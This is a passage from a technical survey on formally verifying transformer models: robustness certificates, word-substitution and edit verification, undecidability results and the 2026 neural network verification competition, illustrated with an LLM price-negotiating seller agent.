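In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) kept the boxes small by first training the embeddings so that words the model should treat alike, such as "man" and "woman", lay very close together. They then froze the embeddings and trained a transformer on top of them. For each test sentence, a zonotope-based verifier searched for the largest ε at which it could prove that the prediction stayed the same when every token's embedding moved by up to ε. They counted the sentence as certified if this ε was at least the distance from the words of interest to the related words listed for them.

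One task was to use a sentence built from a 1994 US census record to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The perturbations were to gendered words. A model with 8 layers received certificates for all 20 test sentences, and one with 10 layers for only 4, although both were 88% accurate. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, a 3-layer model was 91% accurate and received certificates for 15 of 20 sentences. Every test sentence had 20 tokens. These models are fairly deep but extremely narrow, with 8 numbers per embedding and 2 attention heads per layer, compared with 768 numbers and 12 heads in GPT-2 small.

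The perfect score also depends on a very small box. Chen and colleagues required an ε of 0.0003, the largest distance from "male" or "female" to any of the 50 words nearest to it. The numbers in the embeddings run from about −1.7 to 1.7, so these words are nearly identical inputs to the transformer. The words nearest to "female" include "deer" and "busch". Covering the nearest 150 words would double the required ε, and the published figures imply that 17 of the 20 sentences would then pass with the 8-layer model. Covering 200 words would raise it to 0.0202, and none would pass. Without the special training of the embeddings, "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and no sentence received a certificate.

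For gender fairness, the goal is to make the words indistinguishable. A seller could also make polite and rude wordings of one offer indistinguishable, but not prices, because it has to tell 95 from 105.

Chen and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens. Even if each of the 20 tokens had 50 neighbours inside its box, a certificate would cover about 10³⁴ texts. The bounds would cover more texts than any computer could try one by one, but still only one in 10⁵⁶ of those possible.

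### Lists of substitutions

With a finite list, the verifier checks only real text. The owner lists the words that the buyer might use at each position, and D is the set of all combinations. If there are 60 million of them, the owner can run the seller on each one. This takes 17 hours and produces either a counterexample or a proof, with no slack from relaxation. Enumeration also avoids the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic, because it runs the same computation as the deployed model.

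But ten more positions with six choices each bring the total to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts and the time to about 116,000 years. At that point the verifier has to go back to using bounds, usually by drawing a box around each position's list, and the box again includes points that don't correspond to any token. The exact method for listed substitutions avoids this, but only within one attention head whose query is fixed.

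The proof also covers only the words on the synonym list. That list is a guess about what buyers will write, and a buyer who wants the seller to fail has no reason to stick to it.

### Insertions and deletions

Swapping words doesn't change a text's length, but buyers also add and drop words. Each token's vector depends on both the word and its position, so deleting one word changes the vector of every word after it.

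*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) presented an early method for such edits, called ARC-Tran. The user states which edits are allowed and how often, for example "delete 'to' or 'the' at most once". If someone deletes "to" from "to the", the word "the" moves from position 2 to position 1. Its correct vector is the word part of "the" plus the position part for 1, but a verifier that added the two parts at the start would still have the part for position 2. ARC-Tran adds them only after working out each word's final position.

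Attention causes a second difficulty, because the last token reads all the earlier ones, and a verifier would seem to need a record of every version of the whole text. ARC-Tran avoids this by computing the attention output as a running average. When a new token with value v arrives, the update is

new average = old average + w · (v − old average),

where w is the new token's share of all the softmax weight so far. With equal scores and values of 95, 110 and 130 dollars, w is 1/2 and then 1/3, and the average goes from 95 to 102.50 to 111.67 dollars, which is the ordinary average of the three. Each step needs only the previous average and the previous total weight. The verifier can therefore merge all the texts that have reached the same word with the same number of edits, and keep one set of intervals for the whole group. Take a message of 20 words with five synonyms each, and allow at most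 two duplicated words and two swaps. There are up to about a million such texts, but only nine combinations of edits used so far, so about 180 groups.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested a small transformer, with one layer, two heads and no layer normalization, that labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed two duplications and two synonym swaps in each sentence, and did not test deletions. Each sentence had few enough variants to enumerate, so they could compare the verifier's bounds with the true answer. For a model trained with ARC-Tran's own bounds, the verifier certified 64.80% of the sentences, and enumeration showed that the model was correct on every variant of 72.71%. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the verifier certified 9.06%, although the model was correct on every variant of 63.32%.

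So the bounds missed most of what was true of the ordinary model. An owner with a million texts to check would do better to run the model on each one. Discrete inputs make this possible, but only while there are few enough texts to run. The drawback is that text has no smooth neighbourhoods. A small change to an embedding changes the scores only slightly, but changing one token of a text can turn "I will pay" into "I won't pay", so there is no general reason to expect a proof for one text to extend to the texts most like it.

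### All strings up to a length

The largest choice is the set of all strings up to some length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can verify a model on this set as a black box, using only its answers to queries. In the worst case, a sound verifier needs about as many queries as there are strings, and that number grows exponentially with the maximum length.

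Suppose the verifier has tried every text but one, and the seller has kept to its price floor each time. Another seller could give the same answers on all of those texts and accept 60 dollars, which is below the floor, on the last one. The verifier cannot distinguish the two sellers from these tests, so it cannot declare the property proved.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs an input set with structure, such as a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading one token at a time. But structure alone is not enough. The set of all strings of up to 20 tokens is a regular language, since the machine only has to count to 20. The argument about the last untried text also applies to any set, however simple its description.

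Access to the weights makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a seller's last layer ignores its input and always outputs "reject". The seller holds the floor on all 10⁹⁴ texts, and anyone who can read the weights can prove this quickly, while a verifier restricted to queries would need to try every text. The exact method for one attention head likewise requires access to every score and value. The exponential lower bound therefore applies to a customer who rents a model through an interface but not to an owner who holds the weights, although the owner's problem may still be very hard for other reasons.

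### A grammar of permitted messages

A marketplace could also restrict what buyers may send, for example by blocking everything except "accept", "reject" and whole-dollar offers from 1 to 999. These messages form a small regular language, and D then contains exactly what can reach the seller. This is an advantage over boxes and synonym lists, where the buyer can always send something outside the set. However, the buyer and seller can no longer chat, and chatting is much of the reason for using a language model.

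The buyer can send any of 1,001 messages each round. Under greedy sampling, the buyer's messages determine the whole conversation. At 1,000 conversations a second, the owner can check every two-round conversation in 17 minutes and every three-round one in 12 days. Ten rounds, the limit in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, allow about 10³⁰ conversations.

Automata theory has a way to avoid this growth if the seller is a finite-state machine too. With 1,000 states for the seller and 5 for the grammar, a verifier has at most 5,000 pairs of states to search for a sale below 100 dollars, and the result holds for conversations of any length. Agarwal and colleagues want to supply the missing machine. They rewrite a single attention layer as the same kind of running average that ARC-Tran uses, and then approximate it by a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine whose transitions carry numbers.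 (Their published formula divides by the total softmax weight a second time at the end, which would turn the average of 111.67 dollars into 37.22 if all scores are zero. The slip is easy to repair.)

To build the automaton, Agarwal and colleagues fill a table with the model's output for every pair of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, this table has more than 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The automaton is usually an approximation, so a proof about it applies to the transformer only if the proof's margin is larger than the approximation error. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they name the table's exponential growth as the main obstacle.

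A better construction may not always help. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each head copies from the single token with the highest score, and proves that for some of them the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the network. A trained seller may be far simpler than these examples, but nobody can assume so in advance.

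### When no algorithm can decide

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies what an algorithm can decide when it has all of a network's weights and the text may have any length. Each network either accepts or rejects a text, and the algorithm must decide whether the network accepts at least one. If "accept" stands for selling below 100 dollars, the algorithm is deciding whether the price floor has a counterexample.

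They prove that the problem is undecidable for a class of transformers that use hardmax, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every network in the class. Hardmax is a variant of softmax that divides all the weight among the tokens with the highest score. In the proof, a text lists tiles row by row, and the attention heads check whether neighbouring tiles match. The network accepts a text only if it describes a valid tiling, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid tiling exists.

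That left softmax open. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, settled it with softmax networks that have just two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. Such a network can count tokens and test polynomial equations on the counts. It could, for example, accept exactly those texts in which x copies of one token and y copies of another satisfy

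x² = 2y² + 1.

Three copies of the first and two of the second satisfy the equation, since 9 = 8 + 1. Deciding whether the network accepts any input requires deciding whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich settled Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations.

Both proofs require texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision can grow with the text, but a deployed seller has a maximum context length and computes with a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that either limit makes the problem decidable, though still very hard. With a limit of n tokens, the problem is NP-complete if n itself counts towards the problem's size. The problem is also NP-complete for simple ReLU networks. With fixed-width arithmetic and no limit on length, it is NEXPTIME-hard, so every correct algorithm needs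 exponential time on some networks, even if P = NP.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the problem is even harder for their single-token heads. It is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means doubly exponential time. They construct networks whose size grows only polynomially with N, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ tokens. For N = 10 that is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Testing would never find such a text, but no buyer could send one, so limiting the context removes this particular danger. They point out that the proof needs transformers that encode enormous counters, and suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot do this and may be easier to verify.

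Length also matters for agents that reason in writing before they answer. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable encoding of relative positions. If the seller could write without a length limit, determining whether it ever offers less than 100 dollars would be as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is undecidable. Capping the number of tokens removes this problem, as does checking one step at a time over every text the agent could write.

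The obstacle for a real seller is the number of possible conversations, not undecidability. That number is finite, so a computer with enough time could try them all, but there are about 10⁹⁴ possibilities for the first 20 tokens alone. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also note that their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods.

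## Robustness certificates for small trained transformers

Researchers have compared transformer verifiers mostly on small transformers trained to label reviews as positive or negative. They take a sentence that the model labels correctly and let the embedding of one word move in any direction. The verifier then searches for the certified radius, the largest distance within which it can prove that the label stays the same. If the verifier is sound, this radius never exceeds the distance at which the label actually changes, so a larger radius for the same word and model means tighter bounds. Other experiments fix the distance in advance and count how many inputs the verifier can certify.

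Most of the text experiments use two datasets, business reviews from Yelp and film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The radii below are Euclidean distances unless another measure is named. They depend on how a model scales its embeddings, so a radius of 0.1 in one model may be a bigger change than 0.2 in another.

### The first verifier for attention

Shi and colleagues trained models from scratch with one to three layers, 4 attention heads and 256 numbers per token. The SST models were easier to certify than the Yelp ones. On SST, the certified radius for one, two and three layers covered 69%, 50% and 29% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the label. On Yelp, it fell from 48% with one layer to 7% with three. Allowing two words to change at once, instead of one, reduced the average radius for the three-layer SST model from 0.173 to 0.083. Each average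 comes from only ten sentences.

Their verifier was also fast enough to use. Ordinary bound propagation works backward from the output, rewriting the bounds in terms of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. In a transformer every position depends on every other, so the verifier has to store a matrix for each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues instead push the bounds forward through each attention layer and write them in terms of the few words that can change. The number of matrices then grows with the length of the sentence rather than its square. On models a quarter as wide, this took 24 to 27 seconds, compared with 140 to 181 for the backward method, and the average Yelp radius was almost unchanged (0.946 instead of 0.947). Working forward through the whole network took about 13 seconds, but the radius dropped to 0.599.

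Even loose radii were informative. If a label depends heavily on a word, the verifier should certify only a small change to that word. Human raters had scored the SST words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). In 100 sentences, the words with the smallest radii relative to their embeddings were on average 0.57 points from neutral, compared with 0.47 for the words that a gradient method picked. The words with the largest relative radii were mostly full stops and words like "the".

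Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as Google's BERT because they considered them too hard to bound tightly.

### Round regions and softmax in one piece

An ordinary zonotope lets each error term range independently from −1 to 1, which describes a box. But if a word's embedding can move by a limited total distance, the allowed region is a ball. To represent such a region, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multi-norm zonotope, in which a group of error terms shares one limit on its combined size.

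Suppose the seller's offer in dollars is 110 + 3φ₁ + 4φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are changes to two numbers in the embedding of a buyer's word. If each change can range separately from −1 to 1, the lowest offer is 103 dollars. If the point (φ₁, φ₂) must instead stay within distance 1 of the origin, the lowest offer is 105 dollars, because the vector (3, 4) has length 5. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. With 256 numbers and equal weights, letting each change range separately overstates the largest possible change in the offer by a factor of 16.

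Bonaert and colleagues also used the fact that attention weights add up to one. They report average radii 28 times larger than the previous best, and the first certificates for long texts in which every word can be replaced by any of its synonyms. Later papers interpret the first result differently. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, write that the zonotopes are faster than backward bound propagation but do not verify more. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *GaLileo*, describe them as more precise but slower than Shi and colleagues' 2020 method. The two groups are probably comparing the zonotopes with different versions of that method, the first with the slow version that works backward throughout and the second with the fast hybrid.

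Earlier verifiers bounded the parts of the softmax step one after another, so the error from each part widened the range for the next. Wei and colleagues combine their curved bounds for the whole softmax before replacing the result with a plane, so they linearise only once. They tested this on three attention networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, using 500 images for each. When every pixel could change by 5/256 of its range, the share of images certified for the medium network rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. For the largest network and a change of 6/256, it rose from 1.6% to 11.6%.

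The same bounds helped much less on text. Wei and colleagues' SST transformer was 74% accurate, and every method certified 68.8% of sentences when each embedding value could change by up to 0.02. At 0.16, the best new bound certified 28.2% and the old bound 26.4%. Softmax was probably not the main source of looseness in that model's bounds.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also treat softmax as a single function. A token's attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so the weight is lowest at a known corner of the score intervals. Their lower plane starts from that corner, and they choose its slope in each direction separately. Their verifier ran about as fast as Shi and colleagues' and certified radii up to 2.91 times larger in the main comparison (the abstract gives 3.24), though most gains were between 3% and 40%.

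### Tuning the planes to the property

The two 2026 experiments on products of queries and keys start from two lower planes that fit a product equally well on average. Shi and colleagues always used the first. But a proof needs a bound that is good at the worst input, and which plane is better there depends on the rest of the network.

Suppose a later step subtracts 2x from the product in the earlier example, where q = 2 + x and k = x. The first plane then gives −1 − 2x, which falls to −3 at x = 1, and the second gives 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. An equal mixture of the two gives −1 for every x, which is the best any single plane can achieve here.

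Huang and colleagues' verifier sets the mixture separately for each product. Every mixture is sound, and the final bound changes smoothly with the proportions, so gradient methods can tune the proportions to the property being proved. They also tried a second family of planes, the tangents to a curved surface below the product. Algebra shows that each tangent plane lies on or below one of the mixtures over the whole rectangle. Consistent with this, the mixtures gave the larger average radius in every setting.

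Huang and colleagues repeated Shi and colleagues' setup with newly trained models and tested 60 word positions on Yelp and 50 on SST. The mixtures increased the average radius by 0.3% to 10%, depending on the model and the measure of distance. They report better results than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The paper's introduction describes this as verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods could not, but the figure includes cases where the radius increased very little. A check at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds on a three-layer model, compared with up to 21 seconds for the baseline, and finding a radius takes about 15 checks.

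In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao reach the same mixtures by another route. At each point, the tighter lower bound is the higher of the two planes, which one can write as

plane 1 + ReLU(plane 2 − plane 1).

This is exact but not linear, so they replace ReLU(z) with a line αz, where α is between 0 and 1, as verifiers do for ordinary networks. The result is (1 − α) · plane 1 + α · plane 2, the family Huang and colleagues tune.

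Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested ten models on 140 problems each. Eight were standard transformers with up to six layers, eight heads and 512 numbers per token. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT with four layers, 12 heads and 312 numbers per token. Distance was the sum of the changes to the individual numbers. With one layer, tuning made almost no difference on SST. In the best cases, it increased the radius by 3.6 times with six layers and by about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. Tuning increased the time needed to find one radius for the six-layer SST model from 11 seconds to 974.

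They also tried a rule that skips the tuning and picks one of the two planes according to whether the ReLU's input range extends further above zero or below it. It added little time and increased the radius by up to 1.8 times. However, the published formulas always give a range that extends equally far in both directions (from −4 to 4 in the example above), so the comparison is always a tie. Unless the software computes the range differently, the gains must come from something else, perhaps how the software breaks ties.

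Better planes and better softmax bounds address different errors, so they can be used together. On a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, Liu, Zhang and Zhao improved the bound on the label's margin by 0.5% with tuned planes, by 1.2% with Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds, and by 1.6% with both.

The exact softmax method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, also from 2026, made a much larger difference on small image models. Their simplest classifier splits an MNIST image into 16 patches and tells zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the method raised the share of correctly classified images that could be certified from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, and with ten digits the verifier also has to rule out nine wrong answers instead of one. In selected experiments on small attention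 models, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per input, compared with 268 to 395 seconds for branch and bound.

### The results side by side

The table gives one representative result from each experiment, usually for the largest or hardest model. Decimals are average certified radii, and percentages are the share of inputs certified.

| Study | Model and data | Allowed change | Baseline | New method | Time (baseline, new) |
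|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2020 | 3 layers, 256 wide, 4 heads; Yelp | one word | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | – |
| Bonaert and colleagues, 2021 | 6 layers, 128 wide, 4 heads; Yelp | one word | 0.0056 | 0.088 | 27 s, 48 s |
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | largest of three attention networks; MNIST | each pixel, 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | sentiment transformer; SST | each embedding number, 0.16 | 26.4% | 28.2% | – |
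| Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024 | 12 layers, 512 wide, 4 heads; SST | one word | 0.009 | 0.011 | 71 s, 72 s |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 3 layers, 256 wide, 4 heads; Yelp | one word | 0.130 | 0.142 | up to 21 s, up to 100 s per check |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026 | 16 patches, zeros and ones; MNIST | each pixel, 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | 0.1–0.2 s, 0.03–0.07 s |
| Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026 | 6 layers, 512 wide, 8 heads; SST | one word, sum of changes | 1 (scaled) | up to 3.6 | 11 s, 974 s |

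The figures for Bonaert and colleagues' method come from a 2024 rerun by Zhang, Shen and colleagues. The baseline is plain intervals in the row for Shi and colleagues and some form of linear bound propagation in the other rows.

Results are comparable only within a row. Shi and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.072 for a three-layer Yelp model, while Huang and colleagues' baseline, which uses the same planes, reached 0.130 on a model of the same size. The models, sentences and word positions differ, and the baseline may work backward throughout. This difference of about 80% is roughly nine times the 9% gain from tuning the planes.

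### Depth, width and radius

Zhang, Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence on depth, because they trained SST models with 3, 6 and 12 layers at several widths. As depth increased, the average certified radius fell from 0.337 to 0.111 to 0.0047 in models with 128 numbers per token, and from 0.233 to 0.070 to 0.011 in models with 512. The radius also shrank with depth in small vision transformers, where going from two layers to four reduced it by a factor of about 130 on MNIST images.

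Width mattered much less than depth. Making the SST models four times as wide reduced the radius by about a third at 3 and 6 layers, but more than doubled it at 12. Embeddings of different widths may also have different scales, so these changes are hard to interpret. Running time grew by 12% to 38% with the extra width, and by a factor of 9 to 11 from 3 layers to 12.

When Shi and colleagues added layers, the nearest words that flipped the label stayed at about the same distance. This suggests that the bounds became looser rather than that the models became more fragile. But they tested only words, and a deeper model could still be fragile at points between them.

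A second sound verifier can show that a small certified radius is partly due to loose bounds. On six-layer Yelp models with 128 numbers per token, Zhang, Shen and colleagues obtained an average radius of 0.0056 with the 2020 linear bound propagation method and 0.088 with Bonaert and colleagues' zonotopes. If both experiments used the same model and similar sentences, the model is provably safe out to about 0.088 on average, and the smaller figure mostly reflects loose bounds. The radius also shrank less with depth under zonotopes, which gave 0.194, 0.088 and 0.025 at 3, 6 and 12 layers. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues added their own softmax bounds to the zonotopes, the radii were 0.216, 0.078 and 0.068, so doubling the depth from 6 to 12 layers reduced the radius by only 13%. The sharp drop in radius with depth is therefore at least partly due to linear bound propagation.

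The newer gains look smaller next to the zonotope results. With linear bounds, the improved softmax step raised the certified radius on the six-layer Yelp model from 0.0056 to 0.0081, but the 2021 zonotope method certified a radius more than ten times as large. Huang and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and Zhao both compared their results with the 2020 method, so it is unclear whether tuned planes beat zonotopes on deep models.

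The radius also shrinks when more words can move. For the three-layer SST model with 128 numbers per token, Zhang, Shen and colleagues certified a radius of 0.149 with two words moving, 0.073 with three and 0.047 with five, choosing the words with the smallest individual radii. The radius did not shrink in longer sentences; with one word moving, Yelp sentences of 25 to 32 tokens had slightly larger radii than shorter ones.

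### Tighter bounds and larger models

Verifiers have improved more than the models they can handle have grown. None of the text models in the table is larger than the 12-layer ones from 2024. Shi and colleagues' largest model has roughly 1.6 million weights inside its layers, Liu, Zhang and Zhao's six-layer model has 9 million, and the largest from Zhang, Shen and colleagues has 14 million. GPT-2 small has 85 million by the same count. Huang and colleagues say they did not try larger pretrained models because of the limits of current techniques and of their hardware, though they expect their method to have a greater advantage on such models.

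A verifier can finish running on a model without proving anything useful about it. Linear bound propagation takes about a minute on 12 layers, but the radius it returns may be too small to matter. Tighter bounds help somewhat. In the SST models with 128 numbers per token, each added layer reduced the 2020 method's radius by about 40%. At that rate, a rough calculation suggests that multiplying the radius by 3.6, the best case for tuned planes, makes up for two or three extra layers, while the 27% gain that Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured at 12 layers makes up for about half a layer.

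Some of the progress also depends on easier models. Shi and colleagues left out the division in layer normalization because it made their certificates far weaker. Zhang, Shen and colleagues followed them, as did Liu, Zhang and Zhao in their standard transformers. Ordinary pretrained models include the division, so a tighter verifier has to make up this loss before it can help their owners.

### From a sentiment label to a price floor

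Suppose the seller uses a small classifier to label the buyer's latest message "accept" or "reject", and it rejects "I can pay 60 dollars". A certificate with a radius of 0.1 for the word "60" proves that the classifier still rejects the message if the embedding of "60" moves by up to 0.1 and everything else stays fixed. If no other token's embedding is that close, the original message is the only one covered that a buyer could send, and running the classifier on it once would have given the same information.

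Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge this problem and suggest combining their verifier with regions built from real alternatives. Bonaert and colleagues' synonym certificates come closest to this, because they cover actual texts in which every word can change. But they prove only that the label stays the same under a listed set of substitutions.

Proving that a seller keeps to its price floor would require much more. A buyer chooses every word of the message, whereas most of these certificates allow only one word to change. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues increased that number from two to five, the certified radius shrank by two thirds. Their sentences had fewer than 32 tokens, but a ten-round negotiation can run to thousands. The text models also produce one label in one pass, whereas a seller that writes its replies makes a new choice at every token.

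Larger radii would not close this gap, because the seller must also reject 60 dollars in conversations far from the certified one, for example after nine rounds of haggling over something else.

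## Results of the 2026 neural network verification competition

The experiments on small text classifiers used different models, sentences and computers, so they are hard to compare. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held yearly since 2020, every verifier gets the same problems and equally expensive hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results that the organisers presented in Lisbon in July 2026. Most of the networks classify images or control machines, and none is a language model. But one benchmark consists entirely of transformers, so it provides a common measure of how well current verifiers handle attention.

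### Rules and scoring

Thirteen verifiers took part in the 2026 competition, which had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. A benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network (in the standard ONNX file format), a specification (in the standard VNN-LIB format) and a time limit. Teams choose their own tools' settings, and the organisers then run everything on rented Amazon servers. Teams can pick from several servers of equal cost, for example one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, or one with 32 and a graphics card. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours.

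A verifier earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time or gives up, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100.

For most instances, the organisers don't know the right answer in advance. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they don't check proofs. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If it does, the other tool loses points. A verifier therefore usually loses no points for a false proof unless someone else finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks partly make up for this. SAT ReLU contains only instances whose answers are known by construction, and SoundnessBench includes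 planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier from several universities that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points in the main track. It settled 3,164 of that track's 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and had one penalised answer.

### Two small vision transformers

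A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of two such networks, which sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. One has 2 layers and cuts each image into 4 patches, and the other has 3 layers and uses 16 patches. Both have 3 attention heads per layer and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The two networks label only 59.78% and 62.21% of test images correctly.

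The team also replaced layer normalization, which had made Shi and colleagues' certificates far weaker, with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization uses a fixed mean and standard deviation, so it only multiplies by and adds constants, and the bounds lose no precision.

The specification requires the label to stay the same when each of an image's 3,072 colour values changes by up to 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file and too small to notice. The region around one image still contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different image files, so a verifier has to use bounds rather than try them all. The team had trained both networks against attacks of size 1/255 or larger.

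The benchmark has 100 images for each network and allows 100 seconds per image. The team selected images of intermediate difficulty by first removing every image on which a strong attack found a counterexample and every image that basic linear bounds could easily certify.

| Verifier | Proofs reported, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
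| n2v | 20 |

No tool found a counterexample. The benchmark dates from 2023, and in 2026 the overall winner still left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved. The benchmark's networks have less than a thousandth as many parameters as the layers of GPT-2 small.

### The 200 proofs reported by ACT

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported a proof for every instance. The organisers scored all 200 as correct, for 2,000 points, but under the rules this only means that no other tool supplied a valid counterexample. A program that reported 200 proofs without analysing the network would have received the same score. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

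SobolBox, another entrant, runs a network on many sample inputs, then searches near the most promising inputs for the worst outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report the property as proved. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks, but on a third it lost 300 points for two answers about properties that other tools had refuted.

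ACT also received penalties for three answers on the ACAS Xu benchmark (the aircraft networks) and seven on Dist Shift, a set of problems about distorted handwritten digits. The organisers' count of penalties combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. The verifier Agate, for instance, received 955 penalties after a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The published totals imply that at least two of ACT's three ACAS Xu penalties were for alleged counterexamples to true properties. All seven Dist Shift penalties concern properties that other tools had refuted, so ACT either reported false proofs or failed to submit valid counterexamples, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

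ACT's 200 proofs are surprising given its other results. It finished tenth overall. On the CIFAR-100 image networks, it proved 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. On safeNLP, where the networks have a single layer of ReLUs, it proved 139, while α,β-CROWN proved 418. But it took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, not counting startup, for each of the first 117 transformer instances, many of which no other tool could prove in 100 seconds.

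ACT's answers may still be correct. The attack that the designers used to select images restarts from 1,000 random points, so if it found nothing, the label probably stays the same for most of these images. ACT also compares its bounds with sample runs of the network, which would catch some errors. But an unsound verifier can give 200 correct answers on a benchmark like this, so the result is weak evidence that ACT can prove anything about transformers.

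The safer figure is α,β-CROWN's 123. Its proofs on this benchmark have been checked no more strictly than ACT's, but only one of its more than 3,000 answers was penalised, and Vibecheck, a separately written verifier, reached a figure almost as high. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs of the properties they report as true. A separate program could then check those proofs and settle cases like this one.

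### Parameter count and difficulty

The image classifier VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as either vision transformer. α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 VGGNet16 instances, most in less than 30 seconds and the last three in about 18 minutes each. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on this and several other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
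|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence embeddings) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (binary networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
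| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The cGAN networks show why the number of inputs matters. Each one combines a network that generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance with a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. Some of these networks contain vision transformers, and the largest has 68 million parameters, but they all take only five numbers as input, the requested distance and four random values that vary the scene. A verifier can halve each of the five input ranges to get 32 smaller boxes, on which its bounds are tighter. Doing the same to the 3,072 inputs of the small vision transformers would give more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. In another benchmark, artificial networks with up to 67 million parameters have only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all 32 instances.

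VGGNet16 has far too many inputs for this, but its nonlinear steps, ReLUs and taking the largest of several numbers, are simpler. If the allowed changes are so small that a ReLU's input stays positive, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged and the bound is exact. A large network can therefore be almost entirely linear over a small region. The product of a query and a key, by contrast, is never exactly linear while both can vary.

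The specifications differ too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two designs. Some VGGNet16 instances allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes easy images, so its 61.5% success rate doesn't apply to images picked at random. The traffic-sign networks are hard to verify because they round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, so a tiny change can make a value jump. No verifier proved any property of these networks.

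The aircraft networks give an idea of how much verifiers have improved on a fixed problem. In the original study, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. But these networks have just 300 neurons and five inputs each. A bargaining model is harder to verify because the buyer influences thousands of input numbers and every layer contains attention.

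### Verified sentences and a refuted voice network

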